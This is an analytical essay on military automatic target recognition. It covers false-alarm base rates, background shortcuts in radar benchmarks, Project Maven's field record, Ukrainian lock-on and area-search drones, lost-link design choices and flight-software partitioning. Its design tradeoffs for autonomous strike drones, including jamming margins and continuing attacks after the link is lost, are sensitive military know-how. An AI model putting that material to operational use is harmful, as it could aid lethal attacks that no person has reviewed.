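Most of the reports are wrong because there are 500 civilian vehicles for every tank. With 20 tanks and only 20 civilian vehicles, about 99% of the same software's reports would be right. Detecting every tank would raise the share of correct reports only from 16% to 17%. Cutting the share of civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 66%.

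*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a similar argument about a war in the western Pacific. If commercial ships have had time to leave an area, most of the ships that remain are hostile, so American planners might accept algorithms that can't identify the ships they find. This reasoning is sound only if the civilian ships have actually left.

Engineers can also trade missed targets for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing the minimum score for reporting a target. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots detection probability against false-alarm probability at every possible setting. Suppose a stricter setting lowers detection from 95% to 80% and the share of civilian vehicles misread as tanks from 1% to 0.1%. Among 20 tanks and 10,000 civilian vehicles, the software now reports 16 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, so 62% of its reports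 are right, but it misses four tanks instead of one. The curve describes only the test images used to produce it, and the same setting may produce quite different error rates on new images.

A second look can do better than a stricter setting if its errors are independent of the first look's. Suppose the system reports a tank only when both looks identify one. The second look confirms 95% of the 19 tanks, or about 18, and misreads 1% of the 100 civilian vehicles that the first look mistook for tanks, leaving one false report. About 95% of the reports are now right, but the system misses one more tank.

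A second look by the same model doesn't help nearly as much. As with successive video frames, whatever misled the model the first time, such as a long pipe on a truck's roof, is probably still there. If the model repeats 80 of its 100 mistakes and confirms all 19 tanks, only 19% of the reports it confirms are right. A view from another side, a different kind of sensor or a model with different training data is more useful.

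### What near-perfect scores on MSTAR measured

Benchmark scores usually leave out this problem of rare targets. In a typical classification test, every image contains one vehicle of a listed type, and the network only has to choose from the list. A score of 99% on MSTAR, a set of American radar images from the 1990s, therefore doesn't imply a false-alarm rate of 1%. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies in the field still use MSTAR.

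Its standard test is also easy, since the depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) differs by only two degrees between training and test. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes harder, "extended" tests, which raise the angle to 30 or 45 degrees, use different versions of the vehicles or add noise. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) treated extending the networks' strong performance to such conditions as a task for future research.

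The background is a bigger problem. According to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), images of one MSTAR vehicle type often share the same background, so a network can identify the type from the ground around the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested this by blanking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel image, which removed the vehicle and left a narrow frame of ground. A modern network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten types.

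The network scored 98.5% when Shaya trained and tested it on the vehicles alone, so it doesn't need the background. But a network trained on whole images still comes to rely on the background. In earlier work that Shaya reviews, erasing the background from the test images cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and substituting other backgrounds cut it to between 50% and 60%. Researchers had warned about this reliance since 2004.

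### New scenes, steeper angles and missing vehicles

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They used a radar on a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings, from bare soil to a city, at four depression angles. They then trained ten classifiers under some conditions and tested them under others:

| Difference between training and test | Best accuracy | Worst accuracy |
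|---|---|---|
| None (random split of the images) | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 60.9% |
| Polarization of the radar waves | 84.6% | 49.0% |
| Depression angle (15° to 30°, 45° and 60°) | 43.1% | 21.8% |
| Scene (open ground to city, factory and woodland) | 33.6% | 12.9% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% | 14.9% |

The best classifiers performed fairly well with a new frequency band or polarization, but none performed well with a new scene or a large change of angle. Liu and colleagues report finding no good method for either of the last two changes.

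These are harsh tests. Many of the 40 types are similar cars and vans, and mistaking one for another counts as much as mistaking a car for a lorry. For the scene test, the networks trained only on sandstone and bare soil. A system that only has to separate tanks from cars, with more varied training images, should do better. But similarity between the types can't explain the drop, because the 96.4% comes from the same 40 types.

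Shaya traced part of the drop to the background. The same network design was right on 96.8% of held-out images from its training scenes but only 22.8% of images from new scenes. A version given only the vehicles scored 30.8% in the new scenes, so the unfamiliar background had been misleading the network. SARATR-X, a foundation model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 16.8% in the new scenes. On MSTAR images with the vehicles removed, it scored 79.2%, compared with the other network's 73.3%, which suggests that it relied on the background even more. Both scored 99.1% on the ordinary MSTAR test, so a buyer comparing those scores would see no difference.

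Shaya also measured how much accuracy fell when the depression angle differed from those in the training data, which was fixed at 230 images per vehicle type. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help, though it might with a much larger collection.

In another experiment, the network trained on images of 30 vehicle types at both a shallow and a steep angle, 45 degrees apart, and of ten other types at the shallow angle only. At the steep angle, it correctly identified 68.6% of the images of the 30 types and 9.0% of the images of the ten. It labeled 89.5% of the ten types' images as one of the 30, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. When the network had no steep-angle training images of any of the 40 types, its accuracy was 22.4%, so adding those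 images for 30 types made it worse at recognizing the other ten.

A user who sees the system handle most vehicles well would have little reason to suspect that it handles the rest poorly. Vehicles missing from the library entirely are harder, because the network has no correct name for them. Shaya suggests a simple safeguard for known types. Since the viewing angle is known, the system can refer an image to an analyst whenever a candidate type has no library images from a similar angle.

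The ATRNet-STAR results are also weak evidence of how well systems recognise objects that span only a few pixels. At the dataset's resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres, a 4.5-metre car is at least 30 pixels long, but at one-metre resolution it is only four or five. Most of the large radar datasets for object detection come from satellites with resolutions coarser than a metre, and Liu and colleagues consider vehicles in such images hard to detect or classify in complex scenes.

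### Trials and wartime use

Public figures from military trials are scarce, but they show similar drops. In December 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) carried a report of a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson had described. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slanting angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. The program estimated its own success rate at 90%, but the real rate was about 25%. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change reduced the program's accuracy.

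More is known about Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, although most details come from journalists. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an early report that, a week into combat trials, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both figures could be correct, because software that labels most real objects correctly can still produce more false detections than correct ones.

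The early software was also hard to use. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software analyzed each video frame separately, so its detections flickered on and off. It also marked everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

Later versions improved but didn't always work in new places. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The background effect seen in the radar benchmarks thus also appears in video from real operations. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models weren't adapted to snow or to tanks. Bateman and Manson describe how the Americans collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The retrained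 algorithms then began to find Russian tanks. Such errors can be fixed quickly if someone notices them and can get new images.

Manson also reports that target recognition aboard American drones had not succeeded by early 2026. Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, but engineers struggled to fit them to many different drones. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. People review the software's labels, but CSIS gives no figure for how often those labels are wrong.

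### Weather, damage, deception and wrong labels

Clutter is anything in a scene that hides a target or resembles one. Liu and colleagues compared radar images of the same SUV in different settings. The radar shadows of nearby factory buildings could weaken the SUV's echo, and echoes from surrounding trees could overlap it. In the woodland part of their scene test, the best method was right 27.6% of the time. SARATR-X, which had the highest score under familiar conditions, was right 2.7% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among 40 types.

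Weather affects cameras and infrared sensors more than radar. Snow changes the whole background. In an infrared image, parts of a vehicle may be as warm as the ground behind them and disappear into it, while ground heated by the exhaust looks like part of the vehicle. Testers can easily overlook more mundane problems, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions dead insects on the window in front of the sensor.

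Damage and modifications change the target itself. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven's algorithms had difficulty with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Fuel drums on the back of a T-72 caused similar problems for SAIP's templates in the 1990s. Even a correct label can mislead a commander when the tank is wrecked, because "tank" doesn't indicate whether the vehicle can still fight.

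Camouflage makes a system miss real targets, and decoys make it report false ones. In late 2020, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, American soldiers and marines used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank at an army base. The inflatable was the exercise's intended target, but an enemy's inflatable tank might well have passed as a real one. A second sensor can help, since a cheap decoy may have the right shape but the wrong heat signature.

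Neural networks are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are patterns calculated to change a network's output. These patterns may look meaningless to a person or be invisible. Zhou and colleagues list adversarial inputs and electronic jamming among the kinds of interference a recognition system should withstand. Altering a stored image is much easier than altering a vehicle that a sensor sees from changing angles and distances, so an attack's success in the laboratory doesn't show how well it would work in the field. Still, an average error rate from ordinary tests offers little assurance, because an enemy can look for the conditions in which the system performs worst.

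Some recorded errors come from the labels. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that what engineers call "truth" in a field test is expert opinion, and the experts can be wrong, especially about vehicles that nobody deliberately placed in the scene. Radar images are particularly hard to label because, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only a well-trained and experienced eye can see the subtle differences between them. A network trained on wrong labels learns wrong answers, and wrong labels in the test set distort its score. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will score only 95%, and one that has learned the labellers' mistakes may score higher.

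### Whether machines err less than people

People also misidentify targets, especially when they are tired, frightened or rushed. A machine doesn't get tired or frightened, and it can watch every frame. Manson told Bateman that before Maven, five people might watch drone video all day and still miss a lot. During a live raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed.

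Kraus recounts that a Maven team member who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 told Manson that "[a]n algorithm would never have taken that shot." Another argued that ten civilians killed in an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had used AI on its drone feeds sooner. A Google engineer who had opposed the project replied that people always promise AI will save lives but don't say how. Kraus finds the engineer's objection easy to dispute, since AI can spot civilians whom people miss, but considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear.

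The friendly-fire and Kabul arguments compare a real human failure with a hypothetical machine success. In Kabul, software that detected people might have warned the crew about civilians near the car. But the Americans were also wrong about who the driver was and what he was carrying, and software that correctly labelled objects as "car" and "person" would not have revealed those mistakes.

A fair comparison would test people and software on the same unfamiliar scenes, with a realistic share of civilian objects, and measure both misses and false alarms. The people would need to work under realistic fatigue, noise and time pressure. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes two ways such a test can go wrong. People learn from the test images, whereas typical recognition software doesn't. The software may also receive better data, such as 120 finely graded frames a second when the person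 sees 30 coarser ones. Unequal data is fine for comparing whole systems as the military would use them, but the result doesn't show whether people or software are better at recognition.

The test should also include people working with the software, as they do with Maven, and report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Software probably has its best chance of outperforming people in long, monotonous searches of familiar terrain. Its drop in performance on new scenes suggests that people could do better elsewhere, although most of the studies that found this drop didn't test people on the same images.

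A machine that errs less often per strike could still cause more mistaken strikes in total if it makes more strikes possible. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets in Iran as ten times what was possible before Maven's current software. With ten times as many strikes, the error rate per strike would have to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same.

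## Moving recognition and engagement from the ground station to the vehicle

Project Maven's recognition software runs on the ground, and people review its labels before a strike. Attack drones in Ukraine increasingly carry recognition and guidance software, largely because jamming keeps cutting the radio link to the pilot. Moving the software aboard changes what the operator can see and how late they can stop an attack.

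### Three ways to divide the work

Designers can divide an attack between the operator and the vehicle in three main ways:

| | What crosses the data link | If the link fails | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote guidance | Video to the pilot, steering commands to the vehicle | The attack usually fails | Just before impact |
| Lock-on | The same until the lock, then at most small corrections | The vehicle flies on to the target | The lock, usually seconds before impact |
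| Area search | Nothing essential after launch | The search and attack can go on | The launch, minutes or hours before impact |

First-person-view (FPV) drones are small, cheap aircraft, most of which a pilot guides remotely by watching video from the front camera. The pilot finds a target, identifies it and steers the drone into it, and can turn away at any point while the link works. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers, reports video delays of two to three seconds. A car at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time. The picture may also vanish shortly before impact, when the drone drops behind trees or a hill.

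With lock-on, the pilot flies the drone to the area and picks the target, and software flies the final stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a flight that a reporter watched at a Ukrainian test site. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving, a red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock, and the pilot let go of the control stick. The drone then flew to the car by itself. According to CSIS, the drone's maker, The Fourth Law, uses one algorithm to follow the target in the image and another to fly the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

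The Fourth Law's software takes over for the last 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in 18 seconds, which is long enough for a civilian car to pull up or for soldiers to surrender. With VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian guidance system, a pilot who still has a link can nudge the drone towards a particular part of the target. The pilot can call off the attack only if the designers kept a command for doing so.

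A munition can also lose its lock and hit something no operator selected, even if an operator chose the original target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 that locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

Pilots sometimes rely mostly on the software to choose a target. In an October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, Martyshchenko quotes a user who says the AI can detect a target a kilometre away and put a square around it when the user can't see it at all. A pilot who confirms that target has formally selected it, so the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, but the pilot has added little to the software's assessment.

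For an area search, the operator sets the area, the types of target and usually a time limit before launch. The vehicle flies there, searches with its own recognition software and attacks an object that fits the target profile. Harpy has long done this by detecting radars' emissions, which vary far less than a target vehicle's appearance on camera.

InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, describes Ukrainian drones that can recognise dozens of categories of military object. The operator sets parameters before launch, and the system then helps to find and classify targets. This description doesn't specify who orders the attack, and setting parameters in advance doesn't by itself make a drone an area-search weapon.

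### Why functions move aboard

A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal with strong radio noise on the drone's frequencies. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover wide areas. A drone that locks on to its target from outside a small jammer's range no longer needs the pilot's signal once it gets inside. Lock-on helps less when the jamming starts near the launch site, because the pilot must first get the drone close enough to see a target. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer complained in 2024 of Russian jamming along the front line that was meant to prevent this or had that effect. Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian drones, and hills block the signal even without jamming.

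Radio delay matters most against moving targets. When a drone and a vehicle approach each other head-on, the pilot has little time to correct the course, and some of that time passes before the picture arrives. Software aboard the drone can correct the course without waiting for the radio link.

Armies also want to use fewer people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that hitting a target with one FPV drone takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. Lock-on makes the pilot's job easier, and soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. But each drone still needs a pilot to fly it to the target area. One person can launch many drones only if the drones also navigate and search by themselves, and that person then has less attention for each drone.

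### A link budget for video and target reports

Bandwidth is the other constraint. Suppose a drone's video takes 4 Mbit/s and a stream of target reports takes 1 kbit/s. A report with a class, score, position, speed and time might fit into 20 bytes, or 160 bits, so 1 kbit/s is enough for about six reports a second. A shared channel of 20 Mbit/s has room for five video feeds or, ignoring overhead, 20,000 streams of reports.

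The slower stream also survives more interference. To read a bit reliably, a receiver needs a minimum ratio of energy per bit to noise. The energy per bit is the received power P divided by the data rate R, so the requirement is:

P / (R × N₀) ≥ required ratio

N₀ is the noise power per hertz of bandwidth. Cutting R from 4 million to 1,000 bits a second lets the link work with 1/4,000 of the received power, a difference of 36 decibels. In free space, received power falls with the square of distance, so the same transmitter could reach √4,000, or about 63, times as far. At the original distance, the link could tolerate 4,000 times as much noise. Real drones gain less because the horizon still blocks the signal and a powerful jammer close to the receiver can overwhelm it.

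Without video, the operator has no independent evidence for checking the software's identification. They receive only "tank, 0.95" and a set of coordinates, and would receive the same message if the software had mistaken a harvester for a tank. In the earlier example of 119 reported tanks, of which 19 were real, an operator with good video could reject many of the 100 false reports. An operator with only the reports would have little basis for deciding which to reject. They also wouldn't know about objects the software doesn't report, such as a bus parked beside the target.

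Designers can compromise by sending a still image with each report. A 50-kilobyte image contains 400,000 bits, which takes a tenth of a second to send at 4 Mbit/s but almost seven minutes at 1 kbit/s. At 100 kbit/s it takes four seconds and uses a fortieth of the capacity that the video needs. This seems to work well when the target is a parked vehicle, but it is less useful when the target is moving. The software still chooses when to capture the image and how to crop it, so a tight picture of the target may leave out the people next to it.

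Video can be poor evidence as well. CSIS notes that many FPV drones still use low-resolution analogue video because it is cheap and reliable.

### What it costs to carry the software

An onboard computer draws power from the vehicle's battery, and its weight displaces battery or payload. A 10-watt computer shortens the flight by about 2% on a quadcopter that needs 500 watts to hover, and by 17% on an efficient fixed-wing drone that needs 50 watts. Modules for simple guidance are now small and inexpensive. The Ukrainian modules that CSIS describes are usually smaller than a bar of soap, and the one made by The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100.

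Small computers can run only small models. Ukrainian developers often train a separate model for a particular task or camera, and CSIS reports that this gives better accuracy on drone footage than one large general model. Developers can also retrain small models quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. However, each model works in a narrower range of conditions, so somebody has to keep track of which drone carries which model.

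Estimates of how far away these models can recognise targets differ. CSIS gives an average distance of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both may be correct if they describe different cameras and targets.

Capture also becomes a bigger problem, because the enemy might learn from the onboard model what it is trained to recognize and what it misses. A drone that only relays video holds few secrets. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software, and VGI-9 requires a PIN before each mission. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks but needs much longer to copy encrypted software.

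A vehicle also has less context than a command post. Ukrainian commanders use Delta, a battlefield management system that combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians. An attack drone has its own sensors and the data its crew loaded before launch. If friendly troops enter the area after launch, or villagers start to leave along the road, the drone can receive that information only from its camera or over a link that may no longer work.

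### What the vehicle does when the link fails

Designers have to choose before the flight how the vehicle will respond if it loses its link. The usual choices are to return, loiter, abort or continue, and each has different consequences when the vehicle carries a weapon.

Returning after the link is lost saves the vehicle and stops the attack, but it brings a live warhead back towards the crew, and the vehicle must find its way home, often without satellite navigation. Loitering suits short interruptions because it gives the link time to recover. The scene may have changed by then, however, so permission to fire given before the interruption should not automatically carry over. A loitering vehicle also eventually runs out of power and then needs another response.

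Aborting can mean landing, crashing or self-destructing. For an unarmed drone, this mostly costs money. An armed drone may leave an unexploded warhead where a farmer could find it, or explode over a place that nobody has checked.

Continuing is the most militarily useful of the four responses, but it is the only one that lets an attack go ahead after people can no longer stop it. How bad that is depends on what the drone was doing. If a pilot had locked onto a tank five seconds earlier, continuing carries out a recent human decision, and turning away could be worse if the drone would then crash into a house. If the drone was still searching, it may attack something no person has seen. A sensible design would therefore have different responses for transit, search and the final approach.

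VGI-9 offers a more limited form of autonomy when jamming disrupts the connection. The pilot can activate a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone. The drone does not choose a target, and the pilot can take over again afterwards.

The designers must also decide how long the signal can be absent before the drone treats the link as lost. With a ten-second limit, a drone at 100 km/h flies 278 metres before it responds, but with a one-second limit, even brief interruptions would trigger the response.

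An enemy can also cut the link by jamming it. If drones abort when they lose the link, jamming protects the target, which gives the attacker a strong reason to make them continue. But if they continue, jamming also cuts off the pilot, who might have noticed a civilian and turned the drone away. I find no response to a lost link that avoids both problems for drones controlled by radio.

### What drones in Ukraine do

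Lock-on guidance went from rare to common in about two years. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones. Breaking Defense (2025) cites an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that Ukraine's military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5%. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War still judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale.

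By July 2026, Ukraine was reportedly using AI targeting on a large scale. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates this use to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which hit supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. One defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but it is unclear from the source's account how often a person chose the target first.

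Ukraine also uses lock-on against aircraft. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times that interceptor drones had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since the previous November. With more autonomy, such interceptors could launch automatically when radar detects an attack. Such a system would be closer to Phalanx than to a drone hunting vehicles on a road, since few harmless objects fly like a Shahed.

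The official figures measure supply better than results. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones, and sets a goal of equipping every front-line drone with such systems. ArmyInform's *Smart Weapons* (2026) repeats the ministry's figures. Ukraine also says its AI-assisted strikes rose tenfold in 2026, but "AI-assisted" can mean anything from putting a label on a screen to flying the complete final approach.

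The best-known claim about effectiveness is that guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS obtained these numbers from interviews, and a hit means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. According to the same interviews, highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time without guidance, so guidance helps them much less. The comparison would also be unfair if the higher rate excluded drones that never got close enough to lock on. Breaking Defense inferred a twelve-fold increase in killing power from the planned purchases. That looks too high, because if half of an equally large fleet became three or four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise by a factor of only 2 to 2.5.

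Pilots' accounts vary. One told Reuters that he could not have hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 km away without AI guidance, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. Another told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw" and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. A developer made a similar criticism to the Institute for the Study of War in May 2025, but said that guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones. The later success of the middle-strike drones fits that observation.

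Both armies also turned to fibre-optic control. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries the video and the pilot's commands, so radio jamming can't cut the connection. Russia began to gain an advantage with these drones in mid-2024, while its machine-vision drones were still having trouble. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot. Even so, fibre weakens the argument that jamming leaves armies no choice but autonomy, because within the fibre's range a person can watch and steer the drone until impact.

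There is much less evidence for area search. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made public the most widely reported case, a 2024 test near Chasiv Yar. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and struck without human input. The claim comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. AI Directory adds that the team inferred the deaths after human-piloted drones found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers in the area. This is weak evidence because people there were dying from many other causes, and drones without a link may leave no video or operator log to check.

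Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, but that officials were discussing looser rules with companies. A ban gives the government a reason not to confirm such a test, so its silence is weak evidence of whether one took place.

The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert who says some Russian drones detect, classify and select targets without an operator approving the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in May 2025. Other Russian drones, such as the Tyuvik, attack targets that operators have chosen. *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, but also that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true if "end-to-end autonomy" means that a drone plans its whole mission from a goal, and "fully autonomous" means only that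 it chooses and attacks a target. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judges that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield but could plausibly do so within a few years.

Outside observers have confirmed lock-on better than any other capability. NPR and CSIS both saw demonstrations of The Fourth Law's system, and the many reported strikes make it hard to doubt that such guidance works in combat. Its hit rate is uncertain, and public evidence for routine area search consists mostly of claims by developers and the opposing side.

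### When vehicles share targets

Drones already pass targets to one another through human operators. CSIS describes Vector reconnaissance drones that locate targets and send their positions to heavier Ukrainian strike drones. Software can shorten this process. One vehicle reports an object's position, class, score and time, and the software checks whether another vehicle has already reported the same object. The software then assigns an attacker, perhaps the closest one with a suitable warhead, and that vehicle flies to the position and looks for the target.

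The handover can go wrong even if the first identification was right. A truck moving at 30 km/h travels 500 metres in a minute, so the attacker may have to search for it again and may lock onto another truck. Shared reports can create the same false confidence as successive video frames. If drone A reports a tank to drones B and C, and B passes it on to C, then C may count one sighting as two. To prevent this, every report has to identify its original source.

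Determining which unit selected the target also becomes harder. Suppose an unarmed scout identifies a vehicle, software on the ground assigns it to an armed drone, and that drone attacks. The scout can't engage anything, and the armed drone only received the target. Judged separately, neither would be an autonomous weapon system, but together they have selected and engaged a target without an operator. If a person had approved the vehicle as a target before the assignment, the same drones would form a semi-autonomous system.

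*Defining Autonomy* proposes to solve this by counting software that directs weapons as a possible autonomous weapon system in its own right. This seems right for software that can order an attack. But the paper would also cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which could include a program that only sorts drone footage. It would be simpler to assess the scout, the software and the armed drone as one weapon system and ask whether a person selected the target at any point.

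Large groups that coordinate in this way remain mostly experimental. CSIS found only small-scale swarming trials in Ukraine. The Russian drones that reportedly choose their own targets flew in groups of two to six, with coloured wings to help them recognise one another. In May 2025 Ukraine announced a "mothership" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 km and, according to a minister, can find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the system really was, and it was also unclear from the announcement whether the mothership or the drones it released would select the targets.

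## Separating flight, mission and weapon software

In a drone that recognises targets for itself, the recognition software changes often, but the flight software that keeps the drone level should rarely change. When Project Maven's recognition models couldn't reliably recognise Russian tanks in the snow, companies retrained them overnight. Nobody would change flight software that quickly, because a mistake in it can crash the aircraft onto people below. An aircraft also needs evidence that it is airworthy (safe to fly), and a change to its flight software can force engineers to produce much of that evidence again.

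If recognition and flight software share memory, processor time and data freely, problems in one can spread to the other. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *PYRAMID Technical Standard Guidance Version 1.0* (2025), relatively small software changes in traditional designs could affect the whole aircraft. An engineer who installs a better recognition model might then have to show that the aircraft can still land.

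Designers therefore divide the software into parts they can change separately. Flight autonomy keeps the vehicle flying safely and carries out its basic movements. Mission autonomy decides how the vehicle carries out its military task, such as which road to search or which contact to approach. Weapon software keeps track of the munitions aboard, prepares one for launch and releases it.

### What isolation requires

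The most thorough way to isolate two programs is to run them on separate computers. If they share a computer, the operating system can give each one a partition, with its own area of memory and its own slice of processor time. Suppose the flight software has to adjust the control surfaces every 20 milliseconds. The operating system might reserve 5 milliseconds of each cycle for it and 12 for the mission software. If a recognition model in the mission software gets stuck in a loop, it has to wait once its 12 milliseconds are up, and the flight software still runs on time. Without the partitions, the stuck model could keep the processor busy and prevent the flight software from adjusting the control surfaces.

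Partitions don't protect against a shared source of error. If flight and mission software use the same satellite receiver, a false position affects both.

The two sides also have to communicate, so designers define a fixed set of messages and specify the fields, units, range and timing of each. A mismatch in units alone can cause an accident. If mission software sends an altitude of 1,000 in metres but flight software treats it as feet, the aircraft will descend to 305 metres, which may be lower than the surrounding terrain.

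Finally, designers limit what the mission software can command. It can typically request a route, height or speed but can't move a control surface directly. The flight software checks each request against the aircraft's limits. If the mission software requests a 7-g turn from an airframe built for 5 g, the flight software can fly a gentler turn or reject the request. It also needs a response for when the messages stop, such as holding course for a few seconds and then flying home.

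### Early standards for dividing the system

One of the earlier standards, STANAG 4586, placed the boundary between the aircraft and the ground. NATO ratified this standard for unmanned aircraft control stations in 2002, according to Defense Update's *STANAG 4586*. It lets one country's control station work with another country's drone. The station has a common core, and a "vehicle specific module" translates between the standard messages and those of a particular aircraft.

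The agreement defines five levels of access. At level 1 a station receives the drone's data indirectly, through another system, and at level 2 directly. Level 3 adds control of the payload, such as a camera, level 4 adds control of the aircraft in flight, and level 5 adds launch and recovery. An allied unit with level 3 access could point the camera while the owner's crew flew the aircraft.

NATO (2017) cautions in the agreement's scope statement that compliance "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability". The agreement doesn't cover the operators' skill or the procedures for sharing a drone, so two units with fully compatible equipment can still disagree about who may redirect it.

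STANAG 4586 standardised how a station controls an aircraft, which is of limited use for replacing the software that makes decisions aboard. *Designing Unmanned Systems with Greater Autonomy* (Gonzales and Harting, 2014), from the research organisation RAND, proposed a "partially open" architecture for unmanned aircraft, into which developers could insert new autonomy modules without standardising everything else. Gonzales and Harting preferred this to a common architecture for all unmanned systems. They found that every American unmanned programme had developed its own custom architecture, so a common one would add to the existing costs, and they thought aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels differed too much for one in the near term. They advised starting with aircraft and building up a common syntax step by step.

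### The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture

The US Air Force has since built something close to this for its collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and take tasks from their pilots. It is called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), and it is a published template for dividing the software between suppliers. According to the US Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, another firm can supply the mission autonomy, and both must use an interface that the government owns. The manufacturer then integrates the mission software into the aircraft.

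When a fighter pilot orders a CCA to patrol an area, the mission software plans a route and sends it across the interface as a series of messages to the flight software, which flies it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, an officer calls the mission software "essentially the pilot in the seat".

The government owns the interface for commercial reasons as much as technical ones. An aircraft manufacturer that owned it could shut out rivals' software or charge rivals for access. The Air Force made the standard public on 28 July 2026, along with a companion standard for sensors and mission computers.

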